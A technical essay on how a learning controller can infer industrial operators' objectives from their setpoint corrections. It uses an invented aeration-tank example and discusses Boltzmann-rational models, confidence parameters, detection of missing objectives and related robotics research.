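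Plants that keep good records already have most of the data. The audit trails that Schmidt and colleagues describe include every setpoint change, and Cox needed only the setpoint signal and the crew schedule. An analyst could take the last two hours before each handover and the first two hours after it, and calculate how much the average setpoint jumps. A simple model of the jump is:

jump = c + (incoming operator's offset − outgoing operator's offset) + noise

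Here c is the change that tends to follow any handover, whoever is involved. The offsets depend on the operators, so the offsets' contribution changes sign when the same two people hand over in the opposite direction.

Suppose the setpoint falls by 0.30 mg/L on average when A hands over to B, and rises by 0.50 when B hands over to A. Half the sum of −0.30 and +0.50 gives c = +0.10, so operators tend to add a little oxygen when they take over. Half the difference between the two jumps is 0.40, so A runs the tank 0.40 mg/L higher than B. An analyst who looked only at handovers from A to B would have put the difference between the operators at 0.30.

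The calculation works only if the plant is in a similar state before and after the handover, or if the analyst can adjust for the change. Miller and colleagues propose comparing operators only within the same "regime of operation", so that the effects of a different product, season or level of equipment performance aren't mistaken for differences between operators. For the aeration tank, the analyst would match on the incoming load and the water temperature, which the operators can't influence.

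Matching can't fully separate the effect of the handover from that of the time of day if the load always rises at 07:00. A day when someone works a double shift is a useful comparison, because the operator doesn't change at 07:00. An even better comparison is possible if the plant moves its handover from 07:00 to 06:00. If the peak in corrections moves too, the handover is probably causing it. If the peak stays at 07:00, the cause is more likely to be the load or something else on a fixed schedule.

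The two hours before the handover can also mislead, because an operator who is about to leave may put off a job, as some did at the English coal plant that paid bonuses by shift. B's first correction may then only repair the result. Comparing B's settings with those from the middle of A's shift, as well as the end, would help to reveal this. The analyst should also use the recorded handover time to decide who made a correction, because B may work under A's login for the first few minutes.

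The rest of the shift can also help explain B's correction. If B lowers the setpoint at 19:00 and raises it again at 20:00 after reading the log, B probably lacked information at first. If B keeps it low all night, B may prefer the lower setting, but the night's conditions could also justify it, or B may never have learned A's reason for the higher one.

### Two stable positions

Suppose only A and B run the aeration tank, and the setpoint stays where the last operator left it. At every shift change, A raises it to 2.0 mg/L or B lowers it to 1.6. The changes of +0.4 and −0.4 average zero, so a controller that averaged them would learn no adjustment. If it averaged the setpoints instead, it would get 1.8, which neither operator chose.

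Now suppose the controller starts proposing 1.8. A adds 0.2 and B subtracts 0.2. The average correction is still zero, so the controller keeps proposing 1.8 and both operators have to correct it on every shift. A controller that copied the most recent shift would do even worse, because it would give each operator the other's setting, which they would have to change by 0.4.

A histogram of the setpoints might not reveal the problem either. If each operator's settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, the two averages are two standard deviations apart. With equal numbers of settings from each operator, the two curves merge into one broad hump centred on 1.8. A plot of the same data in time order, with a different colour for each operator, would show a step at each handover.

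This kind of alternation does happen when people disagree. Balaji, Koh and colleagues (2016), in *Genie*, studied thermostats in a university building over 21 months. In one zone with an abnormally high number of setpoint changes, two people who shared an office had conflicting temperature needs and changed the setting several times a day. But some other thermostats changed their own setpoints in the middle of the night because of faults, and one recorded an impossible jump of 12°F. So it's worth checking that a person made the changes before asking why.

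A and B may both be aiming for the same ammonia level in the tank. If A always works days and the load is heavier then, 2.0 by day and 1.6 by night may be the right settings. The formula for the jump can't be used to separate this from a difference in preference, because every handover from A to B happens in the evening and every one from B to A in the morning. Anyone relying on it would attribute the whole 0.4 to the operators. Only swapping their shifts for a while would show whether the difference comes from the operators or the load.

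Even a difference that follows the people might come from missing information, for example if only A knows about a problem with the tank. To test this, the plant could have the outgoing operator write down the reason for the current setpoint in randomly chosen weeks, which would avoid the problem with the order of trials in Durban. If B reverses A's change less often in those weeks, missing information was at least part of the cause. If B reads the reason and still returns the setpoint to 1.6 just as often, B may be acting from routine or may want something different than A does.

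## How does the Boltzmann model separate a preference from noise?

Swapping shifts and running simulator tests takes months, and a learning controller usually has only a list of settings to go on. People don't choose the same setting every time, even when they know what they want. If an operator enters 2.0 mg/L eight times out of ten, the other two entries could be slips, or the operator might not care much about the exact value. The Boltzmann model is the standard way of putting a number on this scatter. It assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always:

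P(choice) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

P(choice) is the probability that the person picks a particular option, and the cost measures how bad that option is under an assumed objective. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. ∝ means "proportional to", so to get probabilities you calculate exp(−β × cost) for every option and divide each result by the total. Many papers write exp(β × reward) instead, which is equivalent if the cost is minus the reward.

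The remaining symbol, β, is the confidence parameter, which describes how closely the choices follow the assumed objective. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and at a very high β the person nearly always picks the lowest-cost option. Each extra unit of cost multiplies an option's probability by exp(−β), which is about 0.90 at β = 0.1 and 0.14 at β = 2.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the model's exponential form mainly from the assumption that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of the other options available. Suppose a difference of one unit gives odds of 3 to 1. If X is one unit better than Y, and Y is one unit better than Z, then the odds of X over Z must be 9 to 1. Adding differences multiplies odds, and only an exponential function does that. But Pitis uses this assumption to work out how an artificial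 agent should choose, so the derivation is not evidence that plant operators choose this way.

### Two logs from the aeration tank

Suppose an operator of the invented aeration tank can choose 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 or 2.5 mg/L, and the controller considers two possible objectives. One is a safe ammonia margin, with an ideal setting of 2.0. The other is saving energy, with an ideal of 1.0. The cost of a setting is the square of its distance from the ideal, counted in steps of 0.5 mg/L, so 2.5 costs 1 under the ammonia objective and 9 under the energy objective. The controller also considers two values of β, 0.1 and 2. This gives four combinations, each of which predicts how often the operator will choose each setting:

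| Objective | β | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia margin | 2 | 0.03% | 10.6% | 78.7% | 10.6% |
| Ammonia margin | 0.1 | 19.3% | 26.0% | 28.7% | 26.0% |
| Energy | 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.03% | Below 0.00001% |
| Energy | 0.1 | 33.5% | 30.3% | 22.5% | 13.6% |

The controller can now work out the objective and β together using Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each combination and updates all of them after every correction:

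new P(objective, β) = P(correction given objective, β) × old P(objective, β) ÷ total

Dividing by the total, which is the sum of the same product over all four combinations, makes the new probabilities add up to one. If each combination starts at 25% and the first correction is to 2.0, the ammonia objective with β = 2 rises to 61%. The ammonia objective with β = 0.1 falls to 22%, the energy objective with β = 0.1 falls to 17%, and the energy objective with β = 2 falls almost to zero.

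Two logs each contain ten corrections. In the regular log, the operator chooses 2.0 eight times and 1.5 and 2.5 once each. In the scattered log, the operator chooses the lowest of the four settings three times, the middle two twice each, and the highest three times.

| Objective | β | After the regular log | After the scattered log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia margin | 2 | 99.8% | Almost 0 |
| Ammonia margin | 0.1 | 0.2% | 61% |
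| Energy | 2 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Energy | 0.1 | 0.02% | 39% |

The regular log gives a high β and a clear objective. The scattered log gives a low β with near certainty, but the probability is 61% for the ammonia objective and 39% for the other. The ammonia objective is ahead only because the average setting, 1.75, is closer to 2.0 than to 1.0. An operator picking at random from the four settings would be more likely to produce the scattered log than an operator with any of the four combinations of β and objective.

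The 99.8% assumes that the ten corrections are independent, which they may not be if they all come from one shift, as operator D's do. After a single choice of 2.0, the probability of the ammonia objective is only 83%, summed over both values of β.

The model's predictions also depend on which options are listed. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The Boltzmann formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%, only because there are ten of them. In the aeration tank, with the ammonia objective and β = 0.1, the predicted share of settings within 0.1 of 2.0 would rise from 29% to 55% if the display also offered 1.9 and 2.1, although the operator's preference would be the same. One remedy is to group similar options and model the choice of group first. A simpler one is to use the steps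 that operators actually use, like the 5-kilogram steps in coal injection at Hashimoto's blast furnace.

An operator may also leave the controller's proposal alone because that's easiest. Pitis describes a version of the formula that multiplies each option's exponential by a default probability. Suppose an indifferent operator would leave the proposed 1.5 in place half the time and pick each of the other settings a sixth of the time. With the ammonia objective and β = 2, the probability of 1.5 then rises from 11% to 26%. Without this adjustment, the controller would count some of the operator's inertia as a preference for 1.5.

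### β as confidence in the model

Researchers traditionally treated β as a trait of the person, often calling it the "rationality" coefficient. If β is a trait, the scattered log comes from someone who chooses almost at random. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed treating β as a measure of how well the model explains the person. An operator who carefully adjusts the oxygen to the state of the sludge, which the controller can't see, could easily produce the same log. A low β would then mean that the controller's two objectives explain the settings badly, whether or not the operator is careful, perhaps because the real objective isn't among them.

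The second reading is much better for a plant because, under it, gaps in the controller's data aren't held against the operator. It also changes how the controller should respond to a low β. Ignoring the corrections makes sense if the operator is choosing at random, but it could be dangerous if the model is wrong, because the corrections may still be good.

Fisac and colleagues had a small quadcopter predict where a walking person would go next. It tracked the probabilities of about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, because updating a continuous range would have been too slow. Between observations it moved these probabilities slightly closer to equal, so that older evidence gradually counted for less. This lets the estimate of β fall quickly when someone who has been walking straight to a known goal suddenly swerves.

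They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, comparing the adaptive β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three methods did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the quadcopter with the adaptive β kept a safe distance almost every time and arrived sooner, while both fixed values brought it closer to the person. When people headed for an unknown goal, the distances were similar, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster. Because the walks were recorded, the walkers couldn't react to the quadcopter, but operators do react to what a controller proposes.

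Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) still use the same joint update in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. Their running example combines a set of possible goals with just three values of β, and they run the predictions 125 times a second on a graphics processor.

Scarce data is a problem in a control room, though speed is not. The cameras in the quadcopter study measured a walker's position about 235 times a second, while the operators of the invented tank make four corrections per shift. Discounting that works well on the camera data can give badly wrong results with so few corrections.

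Suppose the eleventh correction after the regular log is to 1.0. Without discounting, the ammonia objective still has a probability of 92%, but the probability that β = 0.1 rises from 0.2% to 61%. That seems sensible, because one odd entry should reduce confidence in the model before it changes the objective. If the controller instead discounts the earlier corrections by first moving all four probabilities 5% of the way towards being equal, the same entry gives the energy objective a probability of 84%, so one slip outweighs ten corrections. But without discounting, a controller could take a very long time to detect a real change in the plant's priorities. The discounting rate should depend on how often the plant's objectives change, and a rate borrowed from robotics will probably be too fast.

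### Why the weights and β can't both be free

The formula multiplies β by the cost, so we can estimate only their product from the operator's choices. Suppose the ammonia cost has a weight that represents how much the operator cares about it. A weight of 1 with a β of 2 predicts the same choices as a weight of 2 with a β of 1, so even with more data, we can't tell from the log whether an operator cares a lot about ammonia and chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses carefully.

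The example above avoided this problem by fixing the scale in advance, so that being one step from the ideal always carried a penalty of one unit. The problem returns if the operator cares about both objectives and the controller has to learn the two weights. The controller can then estimate only the product of β and each weight, for example 1.5 for ammonia and 0.5 for energy.

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) solves this by requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. The two products then add up to β, so β is 2, and dividing by 2 gives weights of 0.75 for ammonia and 0.25 for energy. This operator's ideal setting would be 1.75, and the model would predict that the operator chooses 1.5 and 2.0 equally often.

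The operator also has to face enough different choices. If the operator could choose only 1.0 or 2.0, the prediction would depend only on the difference between the two products. Products of 1.5 and 0.5 would then predict the same choices as products of 3 and 2, which correspond to a β of 5 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If locked limits leave the operator only two settings, a log of any length can have this problem.

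The scale of the weights is fixed by convention, and the assumed scale may be wrong. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) studied the effect of such an error in simulated two-player games, fixing the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). They showed that a wrong size makes the estimate of β wrong by a corresponding factor but leaves the relative weights intact. In their simulations, the error in the relative weights stayed low even when the assumed size was ten times too large or too small. The error in β doesn't matter for a controller, because the best setting depends on the relative weights and not on β.

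A value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale used to value the outcomes. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) fixes that scale by giving the worst outcome a value of 0 and the best a value of 1, and compares β only between choices that involve the same set of outcomes. A β of 2 for oxygen and a β of 1 for coal injection therefore wouldn't show that the oxygen operators were more consistent.

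Some ambiguity remains after the scale is fixed. An operator may choose 2.0 because they think an ammonia breach is likely, or because they think a breach would be terrible. Helzner found in simulations that β was fairly easy to recover from uncertain choices, but that beliefs and values were hard to separate with realistic amounts of data. Replacing some choices with ones that had known probabilities should have helped in theory, but it narrowed the uncertainty about values by less than 1%.

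Attention causes a similar problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature of a task its own β, because a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup may focus on keeping it upright and forget about the laptop nearby. The demonstrations look the same whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it. The robot finds features that vary a lot between demonstrations, says which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations. This recovered people's objectives better than asking at random. An operator who ignores energy use on a hectic shift may care about it a lot on a quiet one, so a controller would also have to ask.

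### The harm from a wrong β

Many systems fix β at a default value, often 1, instead of estimating it. The two invented logs show why this is risky. If the controller overestimated β as 2 when reading the scattered log, it would favour the ammonia objective by odds of about 76 quadrillion to one, even though the settings look random. Underestimating β as 0.1 when reading the regular log would do less harm, since the controller would still correctly favour the ammonia objective, with a probability of 92%.

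*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) established this asymmetry. It proved that if someone makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under their true objective shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, if an operator who wants to save energy enters 2.5 by mistake, the entry's probability under the energy objective is 13.6% at β = 0.1 but about one in 75 million at β = 2. If the person never makes mistakes, their true objective is among the best-fitting ones for any β, so underestimating β doesn't rule it out.

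They also tested a way of measuring β by giving people a known objective, recording their choices, and finding the β that fitted best. In simulated grid worlds, the fitted β worked better than the default of 1 when the simulated person was very noisy. In a study with seven people, it helped with demonstrations, which were made deliberately difficult to give, but made little difference for simple comparisons, which people got almost entirely right. A plant could similarly ask operators to run a simulated tank with a stated aim. However, the grid-world study was small, and an operator's β could be much higher in a quiet simulator than during a storm at 4 a.m.

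More recent work supports the asymmetry, though the effect of a wrong β changed with the amount of data. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) simulated experts with four levels of β and ran their learning method assuming each level in turn. With few demonstrations, the method did best when they deliberately set β too low. Overall, a slight underestimate seemed better than an overestimate. They leave estimating β from the demonstrations for future work.

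However, a controller that underestimates β, for example by assuming β = 0.1, will be slow to adopt a real safety margin that all the operators share. It may also choose less useful queries. This happened in one of the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, where people were much more reliable at comparing two options than at demonstrating, but the default β understated this. For a plant with few corrections, the joint update over several values of β is safer than picking any single value.

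### Routines with a high β

Suppose operator A sets the oxygen to 2.0 at the start of nearly every shift out of habit, like the operator who kept compensating for a blower that the plant had replaced. If A's log contains 2.0 eight times and 1.5 and 2.5 once each, it is identical to the regular log, so the controller assigns the same 99.8% probability to the ammonia objective with β = 2. This happens because β measures how regular the choices are relative to a cost function, and habitual choices can be very regular.

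A more mechanical routine gets a higher β. If A chose 2.0 all ten times, the probability of that log under the ammonia objective would be 9% at β = 2, 87% at β = 5 and 99.9% at β = 10. Helzner points out that when choices are perfectly regular, the best-fitting β has no upper limit, and only the starting probabilities limit the estimate. A thoughtful operator who varies the oxygen with conditions the controller can't detect would get a lower β than A.

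The Boltzmann model can fit an operator's behaviour well without identifying the right objective. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who cared only about the near future. When this bias was extreme, the model could match their behaviour almost perfectly but couldn't recover their true objective, because many different objectives fitted about equally well. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a robot inferred a simulated person's objective far less accurately when it wrongly assumed Boltzmann choice than when it knew the person's systematic bias. An operator who looks only an hour ahead might keep the oxygen low despite caring about tomorrow's ammonia, and the controller would infer that ammonia didn't matter to them.

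One response is to give each choice its own β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* for language models that learn from people's comparisons of answers. They argue that a fixed β treats systematic bias as random noise. They use a second language model to estimate how likely each judgement is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lower β when that likelihood is high. Even when biased preferences outnumbered sound ones three to one in the training data, models trained this way chose unbiased answers more often than models trained without the adjustment.

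A controller could likewise lower β for A's first correction of each shift. But Horter and colleagues had separate information about which judgements were biased, and the ten settings in A's log contain no such information. The controller would need other data, such as whether A still enters 2.0 when the load is light.

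## How can a controller tell that no objective it knows explains a correction?

The joint update in the aeration example divides a total probability of one among the objectives on the controller's list. If none of them is right, the least bad one still ends up with most of the probability.

Suppose the mixer in the aeration tank breaks down. The air bubbles now have to stop the solids from sinking as well as supply oxygen, so the operator enters 3.0 mg/L ten times in a row. The controller's model includes only the ammonia objective, with an ideal of 2.0, and the energy objective, with an ideal of 1.0. Using the same squared-distance cost as before, each entry costs 4 under the ammonia objective and 16 under the energy objective. At β = 1, the ten entries favour the ammonia objective by odds of about 10⁵² to one. The controller therefore assigns almost all the probability to the ammonia objective,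 even though the operator is adding air to keep the solids from sinking.

A controller's hypothesis space, the set of objectives it can consider, is misspecified when it doesn't include the operator's real objective. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that a learning system should check whether any of its objectives is right, as well as which one is most likely. Like Fisac and colleagues, they treat β as confidence in the model, so a low β even for the best-fitting objective suggests that none of the objectives is right.

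Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, showed that a known goal can look almost certain even when no known goal explains the person's input. They had a simulated robot arm follow a perfect path towards a goal that wasn't in its set of known goals. The probability of one known goal quickly went to 1 because the others fitted even worse. A robot that relied on this probability would have taken full control and headed for the wrong place. But the estimated β for every known goal stayed low enough that the robot would have left the person in charge.

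### Comparing a push with the easiest push

Bobu and colleagues worked with a robot arm that carries a cup across a table while a person corrects it by pushing. The robot's objective is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable quantities such as the distance between the cup and the table. Updating β and the objective jointly after every push would have been too slow, so they estimated β separately before updating the objective.

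To do this, they assume that the person first decides how the push should change the features the robot knows about, and then chooses a push that achieves it. All pushes that produce the same change are equally good under the robot's objective, so the objective cancels out of the Boltzmann formula. Only the person's effort is left. The robot works out the smallest push that would have had the same effect and compares it with the real one:

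β̂ = k ÷ [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

The hat on β̂ marks it as an estimate. u is the actual push, and u\* is the smallest push with the same effect. The model measures effort as ‖u‖², the squared size of the push. λ is the model's weight on effort, and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. If the person used 10 units of effort where 9 would have been enough, the excess is 1. If 2 would have been enough, the excess is 8, and β̂ is one eighth as large.

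For example, suppose the robot has a feature for the distance to the table but not for the angle of the cup. The person twists the cup upright, which also lowers the robot's hand slightly. A light push straight down would have lowered the hand just as much, so most of the person's effort went into changing the angle, and β̂ is low.

### Scaling the update

The size of β̂ depends on λ, so a value like 0.3 means little on its own. Bobu and colleagues therefore add a yes-or-no variable, E, which is 1 if the robot's features explain the correction and 0 if they don't. They told people what to correct and collected the corrections, so they knew E for each push and could see which values of β̂ were typical when E was 1 and when it was 0. For each new push, the robot uses Bayes' rule to convert β̂ into a probability that E = 1.

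The robot then changes its objective in proportion:

new θ = θ − α × r × (Φ_D − Φ_R), where r = Γ₁ ÷ (Γ₁ + Γ₀)

θ is the list of feature weights and α is the learning rate. Φ_R holds the feature values of the path that the robot had planned, and Φ_D those of the path after the push. Γ₁ is the probability that the correction is explained, given β̂, multiplied by how likely the observed change in features would then be. Γ₀ is the same product for an unexplained correction. So r is roughly the probability that the robot's features explain what the person did.

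Suppose a correction in the aeration tank lowers the predicted ammonia by 0.5 units, and α is 0.2. With r = 1, the weight on ammonia rises by 0.1. With r = 0.2 it rises by only 0.02, and with r = 0 it doesn't change. Earlier methods in effect always set r to 1.

The rule limits the damage from a correction that the robot can't interpret, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person wanted. If it has no feature for the cup's angle, it will carry the next cup at the same bad angle.

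The method also takes some care to set up, because its model of unexplained corrections has a parameter for how widely the feature changes scatter. If this parameter is far too large or far too small, r goes to 1 and the robot learns from every correction again. Bobu and colleagues had to tune it using the labelled pushes, and say they can't yet do this automatically.

### Evidence from the robot arm

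The labelled pushes came from 12 people, who corrected the cup's distance from the table, its distance from a person, or its angle. The robot didn't learn during this part. Afterwards, Bobu and colleagues scored the pushes several times, each time assuming the robot knew a different set of features, so the same push could count as explained in one analysis and unexplained in another. β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = .0017).

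The 521 means the test used hundreds of estimates, but they all came from 12 people and many came from the same pushes, so the evidence is weaker than hundreds of independent estimates would provide. The two groups also overlap, which is a good reason to use a probability rather than a simple cut-off. Unexplained pushes gave values close to zero, while explained ones gave higher values on average but over a wide range, because some people pushed clumsily.

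Next, 12 new people corrected a robot that did learn. In two of the four tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Everyone tried both the new method and a version with a fixed β. The main measure was regret, the difference between the feature values of the robot's path and those of the ideal path.

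Estimating β significantly reduced regret on tasks that the robot's features couldn't explain (p = .001). There was no detectable difference on tasks the features could explain (p = .9991), so the extra caution doesn't seem to have interfered with normal learning. Participants also reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections (p = .0046). They didn't rate the robot as any better at finishing the task or understanding what they wanted, which makes sense for a method that only limits what the robot learns.

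The conditions were favourable, though, because the participants saw the desired path before they started and knew exactly what they were trying to achieve. The calibration had also used the same arm and the same two kinds of correction. A plant would have to build its own calibration set, perhaps by giving operators a stated aim in a simulator and withholding that aim from the controller in half of the analyses.

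### When a known objective explains the wrong thing

The method's most important failure appeared when people demonstrated a whole movement instead of pushing the robot. Demonstrations left time for the full joint update, which Bobu and colleagues ran over 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. The robot's model had three features, which were the efficiency of the movement, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. Twelve people showed the robot how to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies, but the model had no feature for distance to a person.

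From one starting position this worked as intended, and the robot inferred low values of β for every objective. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people took the shortest route and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave low confidence in every objective. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the overall confidence, but the robot still slightly favored the laptop objective.

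The same error can occur with the aeration tank. Suppose the broken mixer requires only 2.0 mg/L instead of 3.0. The operator enters values close to 2.0, the ammonia objective fits them almost perfectly, and β̂ is high. More air both lowers the ammonia and keeps the solids suspended, so the two explanations predict the same corrections. But when the sewage contains little ammonia one night, a controller that attributes the corrections only to ammonia reduces the air, and the solids sink.

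The useful data come from quiet nights, when protecting against ammonia takes little air but mixing still takes a lot. If the operator still holds 2.0 on those nights, the ammonia objective starts to fit badly. More corrections from busy days would only make the controller more confident in that objective.

A longer list of objectives doesn't necessarily help either. Bobu and colleagues point out that a more expressive hypothesis space is more likely to contain a wrong objective that fits the data. In a unit with 47 variables, like the refinery Vargan and colleagues studied, some combination of weights could probably fit almost any single correction.

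Correlated features still cause trouble in recent work. *Masked IRL* (2025) found that a learning model could easily learn spurious correlations even when each robot path came with a verbal instruction. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) placed a cup next to a laptop, and the robot only needed to avoid the laptop. None of their models could tell which object to avoid from corrections to the robot's path. They then kept the path fixed and moved the laptop out of its way. Since nothing else had changed, the laptop had to be the reason for the correction, and one of their model designs learned this fairly accurately. However, they generated all the corrections themselves, so it isn't clear how well this works with ordinary users.

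An engineer could try the same thing in a plant simulator by holding the setpoint at 1.5 and letting the operator change the plant instead. If the operator repairs the simulated mixer and is then happy with 1.5, the extra air was for mixing.

### From pushes to setpoints

The effort-based estimator doesn't transfer to typed setpoints. Entering 3.0 takes no more effort than entering 2.0, so the actual effort always equals the least possible effort. The formula divides by the difference between them, which is zero, so every correction looks perfectly explained. A controller using this estimator would learn from every correction, which the method is supposed to prevent.

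Part of the idea might still work when an operator has several setpoints, if the controller treats the size of the changes as effort. Suppose the controller considers only the total air supplied to two identical tanks. An operator raises one tank's setpoint by 0.4 mg/L and lowers the other's by 0.2. Raising both by 0.1 would have had the same effect on the total. The sum of the squared changes is 0.20 for the operator's correction and 0.02 for the smaller one, which suggests that the operator cares about how the air is divided. But this works only if operators avoid unnecessarily large changes, for example because large changes disturb the process.

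The estimator that Zurek and colleagues use is a better fit for plants, because it has no effort term. For each objective, it compares the cost of what the person did with the lowest cost that was possible. For a single setpoint whose ideal value is always available, it becomes:

β̂ = number of corrections ÷ (2 × total excess cost)

Applied to three logs of ten corrections each, with oxygen treated as a continuous quantity, it gives:

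| Settings (mg/L) | β̂ under the ammonia objective | β̂ under the energy objective |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 eight times, 1.5 once, 2.5 once | 2.50 | 0.12 |
| 3.0 ten times | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 five times, 3.0 five times | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Zurek and colleagues conclude that an objective is missing when β̂ is below a threshold for every objective on the list. With a threshold of 0.5, the controller would accept the ammonia objective for the first log and flag the other two. The joint update that Bobu and colleagues used for demonstrations would also work, because it also depends only on outcomes, not effort, and a control room runs slowly enough to leave time for it.

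Both versions need a reasonable prediction of what each setpoint will do, and both assume that the operator wants the value logged. An operator who enters a setpoint beyond the one they want, to speed up a slow controller, therefore lowers β̂ even though the controller may already know the right objective. A faulty oxygen probe has a similar effect. If it reads 1.0 mg/L too high, an operator who enters 3.0 is aiming for 2.0, and the controller is missing a fact about the probe rather than an objective.

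A single correction that lands exactly on an ideal setting makes β̂ infinite, the same problem Helzner noted for perfectly regular choices. Zurek and colleagues prevent this by adding a constant to the excess cost, but a single correction is still weak evidence.

### A missing objective or a careless operator

In the table, an operator who enters 3.0 ten times gets the same β̂ under the ammonia objective as one who enters 1.0 five times and 3.0 five times. The first is consistent, while the second may be careless, overshooting the ideal in one direction and then the other. Their β̂ values match because the estimator squares each entry's distance from the ideal, which loses the direction, and then sums the results, which loses the timing.

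Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β could also mean that the Boltzmann model describes people's choices badly, as it did in one of their own tests. They asked people to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot knew. The robot's formula favoured dropping straight to the table and staying there, but most people lowered the cup gradually because it felt more natural. Individual demonstrations therefore looked noisy even though the robot's list of features was missing nothing. The robot clearly identified the objective only when it combined all 12 demonstrations.

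No formula can identify an operator's objective from behaviour alone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as an objective plus a "planner", which turns the objective into actions. They prove that any objective is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. An operator who always enters 3.0 might want 3.0, might hate 3.0 and always pick the worst option, or might want nothing in particular and type 3.0 regardless.

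A controller can't identify the sensible explanation just by choosing the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and the empty explanation can be simpler still. A learning system therefore needs some assumption about how people go wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far real behaviour can depart from each standard assumption before the inferred objective becomes unreliable.

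We can plausibly assume that plant operators' careless errors go in both directions and that different operators don't make the same ones at the same time, so a missing objective should leave a recognisable pattern. If operators A, B and C all go to about 3.0 when the mixer is off and return to 2.0 after its repair, carelessness is a poor explanation. If only B moves between 1.0 and 3.0, and the changes are unrelated to the mixer, the load or anything else in the historian, carelessness becomes more likely.

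The assumption can fail, since three operators who learned from the same trainer may share a mistake, and B may be the only one who has noticed a real problem. But the pattern is still much more informative than β̂, and to find it the analyst only needs to keep the direction of each correction, the operator's name and the plant's condition.

### Do the corrections contain information?

Outcomes can also be used to separate carelessness from hidden reasons. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test that does this and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. They paired patients who had the same values for the nine inputs to a standard risk score, then swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors' departures from the score were noise, the swapped decisions should be right about as often as the real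 ones. Among 1,000 pairs with identical inputs, 42 swaps made the decisions worse and only 2 made them better.

So the doctors knew something that the score didn't capture. This result is relevant because the doctors also looked worse than the score. Admitting everyone who scored above 2 would have been correct for 66% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors, and would have caught nearly as many of the serious cases as they did. An analyst who judged the doctors by their accuracy alone might have dismissed their decisions as noise.

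A plant could compare shifts with nearly identical recorded conditions in the same way. But the test assumes the decision doesn't affect the outcome, and an operator's correction is meant to affect it. Suppose A adds air because a strong load is on its way, and the ammonia stays normal as a result. The ammonia readings then look the same as those from a shift with no extra air and no strong load, so they don't show that A foresaw the load.

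Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, used records from college advisers to extend the test to decisions that do change the outcome. They proved that data on conditions, actions and outcomes can't by themselves show that an action was well targeted. A link between actions and later outcomes is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it, and it is necessary only if we assume that different effects don't exactly cancel. They describe such cancellation as rare, which may be true of college advice, but most of a control room's work is cancelling out disturbances.

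Five kinds of advice passed the test at p < .05. The advisers' logs listed 20 kinds and the researchers looked at more than one outcome, so one or two might have passed by chance. The advisers' written notes were more convincing evidence, and mentioned things like money troubles and personal circumstances. In one case, an adviser had arranged nearby classrooms for a student who couldn't walk far, which no analysis of grades would have revealed.

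For the aeration tank, I expect the test to work better with an outcome the operator can't influence, such as the strength of the sewage arriving over the next few hours.

If A's increases come before heavy loads more often than the recorded conditions would predict, A has information that the controller lacks. If they don't, that wouldn't show that A is careless, because A may value a larger reserve, and increases made for that reason wouldn't predict heavy loads.

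### Newer ways to find a missing feature

In two recent lines of work, researchers try to identify the missing feature as well as detect that something is wrong. Merker and colleagues simulate robots that do and don't pursue each feature, then compare the results to decide which features vary too much between demonstrations.

An analyst could look for unusually low variation in signals that the plant records but the controller's objective ignores. If the concentration of suspended solids hardly ever falls below a certain level while operators are making corrections, they may be deliberately keeping it above that level. The comparison with simulations matters because automatic controllers hold many signals steady whether or not the operator cares about them.

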